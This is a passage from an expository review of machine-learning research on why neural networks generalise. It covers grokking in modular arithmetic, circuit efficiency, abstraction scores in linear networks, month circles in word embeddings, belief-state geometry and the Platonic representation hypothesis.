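| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
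| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |

The second frequency widens the right answer's lead. This matters much more modulo 113, where some wrong answer scores 0.998 with any single frequency. The network of Nanda and colleagues used five frequencies, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Different wrong answers score well at each frequency, so summing the scores leaves the right answer clearly ahead.

Several interventions confirmed that the network relied on this method. Removing any one of the five frequencies from its outputs raised the loss sharply. Removing everything else lowered the loss by 70%, so what was removed was slightly harmful noise. The last layer uses ten directions in the activations, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. When Nanda and colleagues deleted those ten directions, the loss rose from 0.00000024 to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

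Knowing the algorithm also let them look for it earlier in training. They measured how well the network did on its training data without the five frequencies. This performance got steadily worse from about pass 1,400 to pass 9,400, while ordinary training and test loss hardly moved. The network was therefore gradually coming to depend on the circular method long before its test accuracy rose. Test accuracy jumped between passes 9,400 and 14,000, when the network lost what remained of its memorised answers.

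Some networks use a second method, nicknamed "pizza", which Quanta Magazine describes as using the direction midway between the two numbers on the circle instead of adding their angles. Ziming Liu and colleagues at MIT found that about 40% of the solutions in their networks were versions of one method or the other, and they could not decipher the rest. Some of the undeciphered solutions may also be general algorithms, but no one has checked them the way Nanda and colleagues checked theirs.

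### Why the general solution wins

When grokking begins, the network already classifies its training data perfectly, so it cannot be changing to improve its training accuracy. The general solution is simpler, but that alone doesn't explain why training favours it. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) propose in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that training favours the general solution because it needs smaller weights.

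Varma and colleagues' explanation of grokking depends on weight decay, which penalises large weights. Even after every training answer is right, the loss keeps falling as the network becomes more confident, so training keeps raising the scores of the right answers. Larger scores usually need larger weights, but weight decay pushes weights down. A circuit is a set of weights that carries out one method. If one circuit produces the same scores with smaller weights than another, they call it more efficient, and training can lower the total loss by strengthening it and weakening the other. Grokking occurs if the general circuit is more efficient but slower to learn, because the network then memorises first and switches to the general circuit later.

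Which circuit is more efficient depends on the amount of data. A lookup table needs extra weight for every example it stores, while the circular method handles new examples with no extra weight. With very few examples, the lookup table needs less weight. There should therefore be a critical dataset size above which the general circuit is more efficient.

Varma and colleagues tested this on addition modulo 113. To isolate memorisation, they trained networks on random labels, and found that the weight needed for a given score grew with the number of examples. In networks that used the circular method, the weight needed stayed the same. Results varied a lot between runs, and the most efficient memorising networks needed less weight than the general ones.

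They also predicted that a network could lose an algorithm it had already learned. To test this, they trained networks on the full addition table and then continued training on only a small part of it. When the subset was below a certain size, accuracy on the remaining pairs fell to nearly zero. As predicted, this threshold did not depend on the strength of weight decay. The subset contained no new examples and the circular method was correct on all of it, yet training replaced that method with a lookup table. Gradient descent with weight decay evidently moves towards whichever solution needs the least weight, whether or not it is general. With enough data, that tends to be the general one.

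The theory also suggested that the two circuits might coexist near the critical size and give middling accuracy, though it did not require this. Of 200 runs, at least six clearly ended this way, including one with 83% test accuracy.

The main difficulty is that grokking also occurs without weight decay. Power and colleagues used none in their million-step run, although they found elsewhere that it more than halved the data needed compared with most other changes to training. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking in their networks without some form of regularisation. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete, and suggest that gradient descent itself has a similar but weaker effect. That would account for the slower transition without weight decay, but other results are harder to explain this way. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports grokking on modular arithmetic in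 networks whose total weight rose throughout training. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) proposes a different role for weight decay. It argues that without weight decay, training lowers the loss by scaling up the existing solution, until rounding errors stop the network from learning anything else.

The size of the weights clearly matters in some settings. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) measured the overall size of the weights when networks grokked. With strong weight decay, this size stayed between 48.7 and 49.1 across a tenfold range of learning rates, although the time to grok varied sevenfold. But *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026), which reviews the counterexamples, concludes that falling weights are neither necessary for grokking nor a reliable sign of it. The parity network also learned its algorithm without regularisation. Circuit efficiency is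 best seen as one of several causes, and it is well supported when weight decay is present.

*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compared ways of updating the weights of networks learning modular addition. Networks trained with ordinary gradients grokked. Others used feedback alignment, which sends the error signal backwards through fixed random weights, so the updates do not follow the true gradient. With weight decay on, these networks fitted the training set, but their test accuracy stayed near zero for 15,000 passes over the data. The paper's explanation is that weight decay normally removes weight that has no effect on the training outputs, but an update that is not a true gradient can keep it in place. On this task, then, whether a network generalised depended on how its weights were updated.

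Delayed generalisation alone does not show that a network has learned an algorithm. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found the same delay in linear regression, which fits a weighted sum of its inputs and has no circuits to build. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced the delay on images, text and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) warns that similar learning curves can have different causes. In modular addition, the evidence for an algorithm comes from analysing the network's internal computations rather than from the learning curve alone.

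### Large language models

Language models see most of their training text only once, so they do not keep repeating it long after they have fitted it. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for a similar delay in OLMoE, a language model with seven billion weights. They compared ten snapshots from its training, using text and test questions on mathematics, programming, common sense and chemistry. Different groups of training text reached a stable low loss at different times, and accuracy on related questions rose later, with a longer delay for harder material. They found no single moment when the model as a whole began to generalise.

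OLMoE sends each piece of text through a few of its many subnetworks, called experts, at every layer. After the loss on a group of texts had settled, different texts took increasingly similar routes through the experts, except in the final layer. Test accuracy was higher when the routes differed less, with a correlation between route difference and accuracy of −0.93 to −0.98 in the four domains. Li and colleagues interpret this as a shift from memorising individual texts to sharing methods between them.

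The evidence is weaker than those correlations suggest. They rest on fewer than ten snapshots, and any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate strongly. Li and colleagues also sorted the questions by when the model's answers became reliably correct, so the sorting partly explains a sudden rise within each group. A low loss on a text also doesn't show that the model has memorised it. They point out that the loss can settle before the model has trained on the text, which is already a kind of generalisation.

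*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) studied grammar in much smaller models, with 35 to 130 million weights. For five grammatical phenomena, it divided test sentences by how much exposure the models had to them during training. Accuracy consistently became high on the sentences with more exposure before it did on those with less. This delay is clearer, but it does not show what changed inside the models.

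Varma and colleagues expected language models not to show a single sharp transition. Modular addition involves only two circuits, a general one that forms slowly and a memorising one that forms quickly. Predicting text draws on many skills, including spelling, grammar and arithmetic, and their circuits probably form at many different speeds. A single skill can still improve suddenly. Varma and colleagues cite Olsson and colleagues, who traced an abrupt improvement in language models to induction heads, circuits that help a model continue patterns from earlier in the same text. But researchers have not yet explained language models as fully as they have explained modular addition. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points to one reason. Nobody knows the exact rule for most large-scale tasks, so it is hard to tell whether a model has learned a reusable mechanism or is exploiting correlations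 in its data.

### Do the results depend on tasks with exact solutions?

Parity has a perfect solution with two states, and modular addition has one that fits in ten directions, but there is no comparable solution for recognising a mug or continuing a novel. Mikhail Belkin, a theorist at the University of California, San Diego, told Quanta Magazine that modular arithmetic is "a drop in the ocean" compared with what networks now do. Nanda and colleagues likewise say their measures apply only to small networks on one task.

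The objection is partly right, but a short exact solution does not guarantee that a network will generalise. Power and colleagues also tried the operation x³ + xy² + y modulo 97. Although this formula is short, their networks never generalised within the allotted training time, even when trained on 95% of the table. They did learn a rule that looks more complicated, which divides when y is odd and subtracts when y is even. Transformers do not generalise to parity sequences of arbitrary length, although the two-state solution exists. Large language models seem to do ordinary arithmetic largely with heuristics.

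The two tasks also test different kinds of generalisation. In modular addition, the held-out pairs come from the same table as the training pairs, and all 113 numbers appear in training in other combinations. Grokking therefore shows how training can replace a lookup table with a rule, but the rule is tested only on new samples from the same distribution. Only the parity experiment tests out-of-distribution generalisation, and it requires an exact solution. If the network had a 0.1% chance of switching wrongly at each symbol, it would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of processing 10,000 symbols without a mistake. A task that permits only approximate rules cannot be expected to yield this kind of generalisation.

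The forces behind the mergers may still operate on such tasks. Van Rossem and Saxe's equations also cover pairs of inputs whose targets differ slightly. The final squared distance between the two representations is then D/2 + √(D²/4 + A²), where A grows with the difference between the targets. If D is −1 and A is 0.1, the squared distance is about 0.01, so the representations end up close together without merging. By this reasoning, a network trained on photographs or text would group inputs by how similar their consequences are, even where no finite machine could solve the task. This is an extrapolation, because van Rossem and Saxe tested their theory only on tasks with exact rules.

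## The view that the data and the task fix the representation

The merger theory explains why a network comes to treat some inputs alike, but not how it arranges the inputs it has to keep apart. A network that names both the shape and the colour of the toy objects needs four different representations, and four points can be arranged in many ways. Some researchers argue that the training data and the task largely determine which arrangement results.

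*A mathematical theory for understanding when abstract representations emerge in neural networks* (Wang, Johnston and Fusi, 2025) uses the example of handwritten digits classified as odd or even and as small or large. The four groups of digits could sit at the corners of a rectangle, where the step from odd to even is the same for small digits as for large ones. They could also sit at the corners of a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces, where the step for small digits is at right angles to the step for large ones. A probe can read both properties perfectly from either arrangement, so good performance on the task does not require the rectangle. Neuroscientists call the rectangular arrangement abstract and have found it in several brain areas and species.

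### The abstraction score

To see how a concept direction can depend on context, we can give the untilted toy layer a third neuron:

- blue circle (0, 0, 1)
- red circle (2, 0, −1)
- blue square (0, 1, −1)
- red square (2, 1, 1)

Turning a circle into a square now adds (0, 1, 2) if the object is red and (0, 1, −2) if it is blue. The abstraction score for shape, α, is the cosine similarity between these two directions. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Here α is (1 − 4)/(1 + 4) = −0.6, even though the second number alone still identifies every square.

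Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, split the difference between squares and circles into two parts. The signal mode is the part that is the same for both colours, here (0, 1, 0). The interaction mode is the part that changes sign with colour, here (0, 0, 2) for red objects and (0, 0, −2) for blue ones. Let ν be the squared size of the interaction mode divided by that of the signal mode. If the two modes are at right angles, then

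α = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν)

In the example ν is 4, which again gives −0.6.

The score helps to predict the result of a cross-condition test. For a shape probe that uses the red shape direction, Yang and colleagues show that the error rate on blue objects is approximately

Φ(−α·‖u‖/2σ)

where ‖u‖ is the distance between the average blue square and the average blue circle, σ is the spread of blue objects along the probe's direction, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Going from a blue circle to a blue square moves the representation only α‖u‖ along the direction that the probe measures. Each group's average is therefore α‖u‖/2 from the halfway point, and random variation carries some objects across it. If ‖u‖/2σ is 2, the error rates are:

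| Abstraction score | Error on blue objects |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% |
| 0.67 | 9.1% |
| 0 | 50% |
| −0.6 | 88% |

The formula assumes that the probe's readings on blue objects follow a normal distribution. It also moves the probe's cut-off to midway between the blue groups. A perfect score therefore means the direction carries over to the new condition, but the cut-off may still need adjusting, as in the tilted toy layer.

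### How training changes the score

Yang and colleagues worked out how α changes during training in a linear network with one hidden layer, where each layer only computes weighted sums. Researchers have long used linear networks because their training can be solved exactly. For example, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) used them to study how networks acquire semantic knowledge in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*.

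The ratio of interaction to signal is νx for the inputs and νy for the targets (the right answers). If the network has one output for shape and one for colour, the targets contain no interaction, so νy = 0. If it has a separate output for each of the four objects, the signal and the interaction in the targets are equally strong, so νy = 1.

Let λ be the strength of a mode in the hidden layer, meaning its squared size, and let λx and λy be the strengths of the same mode in the inputs and targets. During training, λ grows at the rate

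dλ/dt = 2γ·λ·λx·λy / (1 + γλ)²

where γ is larger when the penalty on the output weights is weaker. While λ is small, it grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to λx·λy. Once λ is large, the equation becomes approximately dλ/dt = 2λx·λy/(γλ), and its solution grows in proportion to √(λx·λy·t). The ratio of interaction to signal in the hidden layer therefore settles at √(νx·νy), and the final abstraction score is

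α∞ = (1 − √(νx·νy)) / (1 + √(νx·νy))

Suppose the inputs are arranged like the three-neuron layer, so νx = 4, and the targets are nearly clean, with νy = 0.01. Then √(νx·νy) is 0.2 and the final score α∞ is 0.8/1.2, or 0.67, while the raw inputs alone score −0.6. With perfectly clean targets, the final score would be 1 whatever the inputs. With one output per object, the same inputs would give −0.33. Two networks could therefore receive the same images and make no mistakes, yet differ greatly in how well a shape probe carries over from red to blue.

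The law describes only the end of training. When νx·νy is below 1, the signal grows faster than the interaction during the exponential phase, so the score can rise above its final value and later fall back. Smaller initial weights make this phase longer and bring the peak closer to 1. The time spent near 1 grows with the logarithm of 1/(initial weight scale), so a network that starts with very small weights may still look perfectly abstract when training stops. In this account, the data and the task determine the final representation, but the initial weights affect the representation researchers observe during training.

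The solution is exact only under strong assumptions. The output weights must always be optimal for the current hidden layer, which amounts to training them much faster than the other weights. Each of the four objects must appear equally often, and the modes must be at right angles to one another in the inputs, the targets and the initial representations.

Yang and colleagues extended the law to linear networks with more hidden layers. At the end of training, ν changes by the same factor at every step from the inputs to the targets. With three hidden layers, the factor in the worked example is about 0.22, so ν falls from 4 at the inputs to 0.89, 0.2 and 0.045 in the hidden layers and 0.01 at the targets. The corresponding scores are −0.6, 0.06, 0.67, 0.91 and 0.98. Deeper networks therefore end with a higher score in the last hidden layer, provided the targets are more abstract than the inputs.

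To test these predictions, they trained small convolutional networks on artificial images of coloured shapes, with 1,000 examples of each combination that varied randomly in size, orientation and background. These networks violate most of the assumptions. Even so, larger initial weights lowered the peak score, deeper networks finished with higher scores, and the score rose from layer to layer in an eight-layer network. These results support the direction of each effect, but not the exact formula.

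### Perfect abstraction at the lowest loss

Wang and colleagues analysed the hidden layer at a global minimum, a setting of the weights with the lowest possible loss, rather than following it through training. Their network has one hidden layer and one output for each of several two-valued properties, and its loss is the squared error plus a penalty on all the weights. They proved that the abstraction score is 1 at every global minimum if two conditions hold. Every combination of properties must be equally common, and the inputs must either be equally dissimilar to one another or contain the labelled properties at least as strongly as any other pattern.

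Searching over weights directly is hard because the loss has a complicated shape. Wang and colleagues instead described each hidden neuron by its response to every training example, and rewrote the loss in terms of the distribution of these response patterns. The problem is convex in this form, so any solution that satisfies the standard conditions for a minimum is a global minimum. They solved those conditions exactly.

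For neurons that use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, every active neuron at the minimum responds to one value of one property. In the toy case there would be neurons for "square", "circle", "red" and "blue". A red square has the representation (1, 0, 1, 0), and changing a circle into a square adds (1, −1, 0, 0) whatever the colour.

The weight penalty favours this layer over one with a neuron for each object. If the four inputs are unit vectors at right angles and all weights carry the same penalty, the lowest sum of squared weights that fits the labels exactly is about 8.8 with a neuron for each property value and about 10.1 with a neuron for each object. Varma and colleagues' efficiency argument is similar, but here the solution with the lower penalty is a particular arrangement of concepts. With S-shaped nonlinearities, the layer's arrangement is also abstract, but individual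 neurons respond to mixtures of properties. The theorem is therefore more about the geometry of a whole layer than the meaning of single neurons. Whether models with different training data reach the same geometry is a separate question.

### Why real networks stop short

Trained networks seldom reach a score of 1. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, a deep convolutional network levelled off well below 1. One reason is that training may not reach a global minimum. For networks with several hidden layers, Wang and colleagues prove only that the abstract arrangement is a local minimum, which is better than its immediate neighbours but may not be the best overall.

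The inputs also affect the score, which could fall below 1 in simulations by Wang and colleagues when the inputs did not meet their condition. Yang and colleagues found the same limit in a different way. With clean targets, a linear network always reaches a score of 1, but a very wide ReLU network does so only if νx is at most 1. For νx = 4, their formula gives a score of about −0.08, measured just before the nonlinearity. As νx grows without limit, the score approaches −1. The task therefore has less influence in ReLU networks than the linear law suggests, and the inputs have more.

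Targets are also noisier in practice. A language model learns to predict the next word, and different words can follow the same text, so νy may be well above zero.

Yang and colleagues proved that, in very wide networks, neither ReLU nor an S-shaped nonlinearity can raise a positive abstraction score, and that both generally lower it. The optimal networks of Wang and colleagues avoid this reduction because each neuron specialises in a single property value. Yang and colleagues instead assume that the inputs to the neurons are normally distributed, so most neurons respond to mixtures.

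They checked this weakening effect in two open transformers by removing one nonlinearity just before the layer they measured and rerunning the model. In every layer of DINOv3, an image model, this either raised the abstraction score for shape or left it unchanged. The original scores also rose from layer to layer, as the depth result predicts.

A test in Gemma 4, a language model, covered 18 differences between languages, such as English and Spanish, using 80 word pairs like "man" and "hombre" for each. Removing the nonlinearity raised the abstraction score for all 18. Probe accuracy in cross-condition tests stayed the same or rose for 17 of them, with an average gain of about one percentage point. The consistency of these results is good evidence that the nonlinearity weakens abstraction, but the gain in accuracy is small. The test does not show that the law for final scores holds in Gemma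 4, because nobody knows νx and νy for its training.

### Word statistics and the circle of months

The theories so far rely on labels for each property. Ordinary text has no such labels, but language models still develop orderly arrangements. The months of the year, for instance, form a circle in their representations. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace this to how often words appear near each other.

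Word embeddings are simple models that give each word a fixed vector. Training makes the inner product of two word vectors approximate log(Pᵢⱼ/(PᵢPⱼ)), where Pᵢⱼ is the probability that words i and j occur near each other, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are their individual frequencies. In Wikipedia, the association between two months depends mostly on the interval between them, so December is about as strongly associated with January as June is with July.

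If the months sit 30° apart on a circle of radius 1, the inner product of two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year. It is 0.87 for neighbours and −1 for months half a year apart. Karkada and colleagues prove that this kind of symmetry always leads to coordinates that rise and fall like waves over the year. If the association between months decays over about half a year, the wave with one cycle a year has roughly 3.7 times the variance of the wave with two. A plot of the two directions with the most variance therefore shows a circle, and weaker directions add ripples.

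Historical years have a similar symmetry but do not wrap around, so they form an open curve. Places form something like a map. A linear probe can recover a year's date or a place's position from a moderate number of these waves, because a sum of waves of different lengths can approximate a straight line. The predicted shapes matched those found in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in the internal representations of large language models.

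Karkada and colleagues then deleted all co-occurrences between months from the statistics. The months still formed a circle in the right order, with "May" left out because it has other meanings. They attribute this to the many other words that also depend on the time of year. For example, "ski" appears more often near "December", and "beach" near "August". A few strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

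This is relevant to generalisation because the vectors captured relations between words that never occurred together in the modified data. The hidden variable, time of year, affects so much of the vocabulary that deleting the 144 entries for pairs of months hardly changes the strongest patterns.

The proofs apply only to fixed word vectors, but a large language model also adjusts its representations to the context. When a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the months form a better circle in later layers. The theory does not explain this, and it does not cover hierarchies, such as the relation between animals and dogs.

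### Beliefs about hidden states

Word statistics don't capture the order of a text, but order matters for prediction. Suppose a source repeatedly emits a 0, then a 1, then the result of a coin flip, and an observer starts listening at a random moment. If the observer sees 01, the next symbol must be a coin flip. If the observer sees 10, the next symbol is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. In both cases, the next symbol has a 50% chance of being 0. But the symbol after that is certain to be 0 if the observer saw 01, and has only a 25% chance of being 0 if the observer saw 10.

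A source like this is a hidden Markov model. It moves between states that the observer cannot see, and emits a symbol at each move. The observer's probabilities for the current state make up a belief state. If the three states are "about to emit 0", "about to emit 1" and "about to flip", the belief state is (0, 0, 1) after 01 and (½, ½, 0) after 10. Each new symbol x changes the belief state η to

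η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾)

where T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the probabilities of emitting x while moving from one state to another. With three hidden states, every belief state is a point in a triangle, and the points that the observer can reach form a pattern that depends on the source.

*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) describes this pattern in small transformers trained on hidden Markov models. The residual stream is the running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its output. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) notes that the pattern also appears in linear form in recurrent networks. The networks represent the information in the belief state because good prediction requires it, but this requirement does not by itself explain why the representation is linear.

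Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, looked for the same pattern in six open language models not trained for this task. They gave the language models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of which they designed. The language models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. Linear probes then recovered the belief states with a peak R² of 0.83 to 0.99, where R² is the share of the variation that a probe explains. Probes for shuffled or random beliefs did very poorly.

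These figures overstate how much the models tracked the hidden states. For three of the four families of sources, probes also recovered beliefs surprisingly well from sequences in which each letter depended on at most the one before it. The models' predictions were typically about as accurate as those of a method that uses only the last three to five letters. But probes usually did better on sequences from the full source, and in two families they recovered more about the beliefs than the true next-letter probabilities could provide.

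Balcells and colleagues also replaced the belief state in the last ten positions with a different one. The models' predictions moved towards those implied by the new belief, but inserting a random belief did not have this effect. This shows that the models use the information in these directions. It remains unclear whether they use anything beyond the probabilities of the next letter, because those probabilities are part of the belief state. Some results were weaker or absent in the Gemma models.

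### Geometry and transfer in language models and brains

A link between the abstraction score and the success of probes in cross-condition tests follows mathematically from the geometry, so it is not very surprising. A link between the score and a model's own behaviour would do more to explain why networks generalise. Zeng and Wang (2026) looked for such a link in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, using a task from neuroscience.

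A player sees one of four made-up words, such as "baf" or "teq", answers "left" or "right", and learns whether the answer earned money. Occasionally, all the correct answers switch without warning. A player who has memorised each answer separately must relearn the answer for every word, but one who understands that the rules have two versions can correct all the answers after one mistake. Zeng and Wang counted a session as showing inference if accuracy was above chance on the trial after that mistake.

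In such sessions, accuracy on that trial was over 90% for humans and about 80% for language models. The models produced fewer of these sessions than humans did, though larger models produced more than smaller ones. When a model showed inference, its representations had a more abstract geometry, mainly in the middle and higher layers. This geometry resembled what earlier studies had found in the human hippocampus, a brain area involved in memory.

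That comparison is correlational, since the sessions with inference could differ in other ways. Zeng and Wang therefore also trained models on sequences from the task, which raised the abstraction score by about 33% and accuracy in cross-condition tests by about 13%. When they directly encouraged an abstract geometry in the higher layers during training, inference became 2.7 times as common. This is stronger evidence that the geometry helps models generalise, although such training may change other things too.

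Yang and colleagues compared recordings from two areas of the macaque visual cortex, V4, which is an intermediate area, and the inferior temporal cortex, which is a later one. They studied two properties of the pictured objects, whether an object was natural and whether it had limbs. Both properties had higher abstraction scores in the later area, and probes for them also did better there in cross-condition tests. This matches the prediction that abstraction increases with depth, but the support is limited because it comes from only two areas and two properties, and because nobody knows what targets, if any, guide learning in the visual cortex.

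### Does the theory assume the factors it finds?

Yang and colleagues assume that two properties generate the data, and Wang and colleagues assume that the network's outputs are the properties themselves. A hidden layer that separates shape from colour is less impressive if the labels already separate them.

If the targets do not vary with colour, λy in the growth equation is zero for the colour mode, and colour never becomes any stronger in the hidden layer. The theory therefore explains why a network represents the properties its task requires, but gives no reason to expect it to represent others that a new task might need. This may be why the orbit-predicting network of Vafa and colleagues did so badly at predicting forces, which its original task did not require.

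Related proofs need similar assumptions. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) proves that the true hidden variables give the simplest representation for a range of tasks. But the guarantee that no other representation is equally simple requires that some of the tasks essentially consist of recovering a single hidden variable. Without those tasks, other representations can be equally simple, although examples become harder to construct as the number of variables grows.

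*Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning* (2026) proves that a network can recover hidden categories exactly, but the proof assumes a layer whose structure matches those categories and at least as many tasks as there are categories in total. In simulations, fewer tasks and a larger layer also worked, so the proof's conditions are stricter than necessary.

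The objection about labels mostly doesn't apply to the work on language, because language models are trained without labels for the time of year a word belongs to. But the researchers still choose which factors to look for. Karkada and colleagues knew the order of the months, and Balcells and colleagues knew the hidden states because they had specified the sources. Most ordinary text has no agreed list of hidden factors to check.

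The labelled experiments also test a limited kind of generalisation. In a cross-condition test, the probe is not trained on blue squares, but in Yang and colleagues' theory the network is, because all four objects appear equally often in its training data. If the training set contained only red squares and blue circles, nothing in it would favour representing colour and shape separately.

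## The view that models converge on a shared picture of the world

The theories so far concern the geometry of concepts within one network. But even a network trained only on images and one trained only on text partly overlap in which things they represent as similar. Those theories would suggest that networks trained on different data for different tasks arrange their inputs differently. Some researchers conclude from the overlap that such networks are all learning the structure of the same world. This would help explain generalisation, because a representation that matches how the world is organised should keep working on new inputs from it.

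### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) claims that networks trained with different objectives on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In the paper's analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and networks gradually recover the world that produced them.

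In their first experiment, Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models that differed in architecture, objective and training data. They grouped the models by performance on a standard set of visual tasks, then measured how similarly the models in each group represented the same photographs. The strongest models represented them in much the same way, while the weakest models' representations varied.

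Comparing a vision model with a language model is harder, because they cannot take the same input. Huh and colleagues used Wikipedia images with their captions, and checked whether images that a vision model places close together have captions that a language model also places close together. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more it agreed with the vision models. Language models that agreed more with one strong vision model also did better on tests of common sense and school mathematics. This is a correlation among models of different sizes, so it does not show that the agreement improved the scores.

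Huh and colleagues offer three reasons for convergence:

- **Tasks.** Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so models trained on more tasks have fewer options.
- **Capacity.** If there is a best representation, larger models are more likely to be able to express it and to find it.
- **Simplicity.** Networks favour simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues suggest that larger ones do so more strongly. This would stop a large model from using its extra capacity for something idiosyncratic.

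None of these guarantees that models converge on a single representation. A preference for simple functions still leaves the choice of representation open, and adding tasks does not always narrow it. If a network multiplies its representation h by output weights W, replacing h with Vh and W with WV⁻¹, for any invertible matrix V, leaves every output unchanged. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, studied this freedom in a linear network trained to reproduce its input. They proved that, under idealised gradient descent, two runs from different random weights almost never reach the same geometry, however much data they have. Adding weight decay makes the geometries agree, so the training procedure can determine whether networks converge.

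Huh and colleagues also describe an idealised world in which convergence is certain. The world is a sequence of events, each with exactly one image and one sentence. One network trains on the images and another on the sentences, and each learns to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time. With enough data and capacity, the inner product of two representations becomes the logarithm of how often the observations occur together relative to chance, plus a constant. The same logarithm shapes the circle of months in word embeddings. If skiing and snow occur together four times as often as chance would predict, it is log 4, or about 1.39, for both the images and the sentences. The two networks therefore learn the same similarities.

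Real captions do not correspond one to one with images. "A dog" fits millions of photographs, and no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues accept that models with different information cannot converge completely. They found that language and vision models agreed more closely when the captions were more detailed, as this account predicts.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

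In 2021 John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a related idea, the natural abstraction hypothesis. A box of gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but almost none of the detail about their positions affects anything across the room. Only a short summary, such as the temperature and pressure, matters there. Wentworth hypothesised that most systems have such summaries, that the summaries correspond to the concepts people use, and that a wide variety of learners will find roughly the same ones.

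A row of 100 coins shows how information can get lost with distance. Suppose a long line of people pass the row along, each swapping a few coins at random without turning any over. The original row takes 100 bits to describe, but someone far down the line can learn only the number of heads, which never changes and takes fewer than 7 bits to describe. If X is the original row, S the number of heads and Y what the distant person sees, then P(Y | X) = P(Y | S). Once S is known, the other details of X don't help predict Y.

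Any learner far down the line that extracts everything it can about the original row must therefore learn the number of heads. This explains why learners agree without assuming that they resemble each other. But a network trained to lower a particular loss may not learn everything that reaches it. Wentworth's hypothesis also differs from that of Huh and colleagues, because two networks could both represent temperature and pressure but weight them differently, and so disagree about which boxes of gas are most alike. Similarity scores therefore test the Platonic hypothesis more directly than Wentworth's.

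### From agreement to the world

Both hypotheses rely on inferring a common cause from agreement between networks. If two witnesses give the same account of an accident, they probably both saw it, unless they talked beforehand or read the same newspaper report. Similarly, agreement between different networks is evidence that they have learned the structure of the world only if their training data and architectures would not have made them agree anyway.

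Agreement between networks does not show what they have learned, even if they have learned something from the world. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) connects this to a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about minds. If a brain state usually occurs when someone sees a dog, but also when they see a horse in bad light, its causes alone do not determine whether it represents "dog" or "dog, or horse in bad light". Similarly, if two networks trained only on red squares and blue circles have identical representations, comparing them does not reveal whether they represent shape or colour.

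Landau and Keren therefore argue that the evidence supports only the weaker claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. To support a stronger claim, researchers would have to show what the structures do inside each model. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align across different kinds of data but calls the Platonic interpretation unmotivated. It objects that the probability distribution over events in the world is not a representation, so representations cannot converge to it. Huh and colleagues could answer that networks converge on a representation of that distribution, as in their idealised proof.

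### Two measures of similarity

Disagreement about the evidence turns largely on how to measure similarity. Suppose three models represent each of six inputs by a single number:

| Input | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| dog | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| car | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| van | 11 | 21 | 16 |
| rose | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| tulip | 21 | 11 | 26 |

Nearest-neighbour overlap measures how often two models place the same inputs close together. It is the share of an input's k nearest neighbours in one model that are also among its k nearest in the other, averaged over all inputs. With k = 1, models A and B score 1 because both pair cat with dog, car with van, and rose with tulip. Models A and C have the same nearest neighbour for only two of the six inputs, cat and tulip, so they score 2/6, or 0.33.

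Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares all the similarities at once. For each model, one makes a table K of the inner products between every pair of representations, after subtracting the average representation. The score is

CKA = ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ / (‖K_A‖·‖K_B‖)

where ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ multiplies matching entries of the two tables and adds up the results, and ‖K‖ is the square root of ⟨K, K⟩. When each representation is a single number, this equals the squared correlation between the two columns. Models A and B score only 0.25, because B swaps the vehicles and the flowers. Models A and C score 0.92, because they arrange the six inputs in the same order with roughly the same overall spread.

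The two measures therefore rank B and C in opposite orders. Neighbour overlap is unaffected by how distant groups are arranged, while CKA depends mostly on large distances.

In the comparison of vision and language models, neighbour overlap reached only 0.16. With the usual settings of ten neighbours and 1,024 image–caption pairs, the models share 1.6 of an input's ten nearest neighbours on average. Chance would give about 0.01 (10/1,023), so the similarity is real, but most neighbours differ. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a genuine difference.

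### Calibrating the scores

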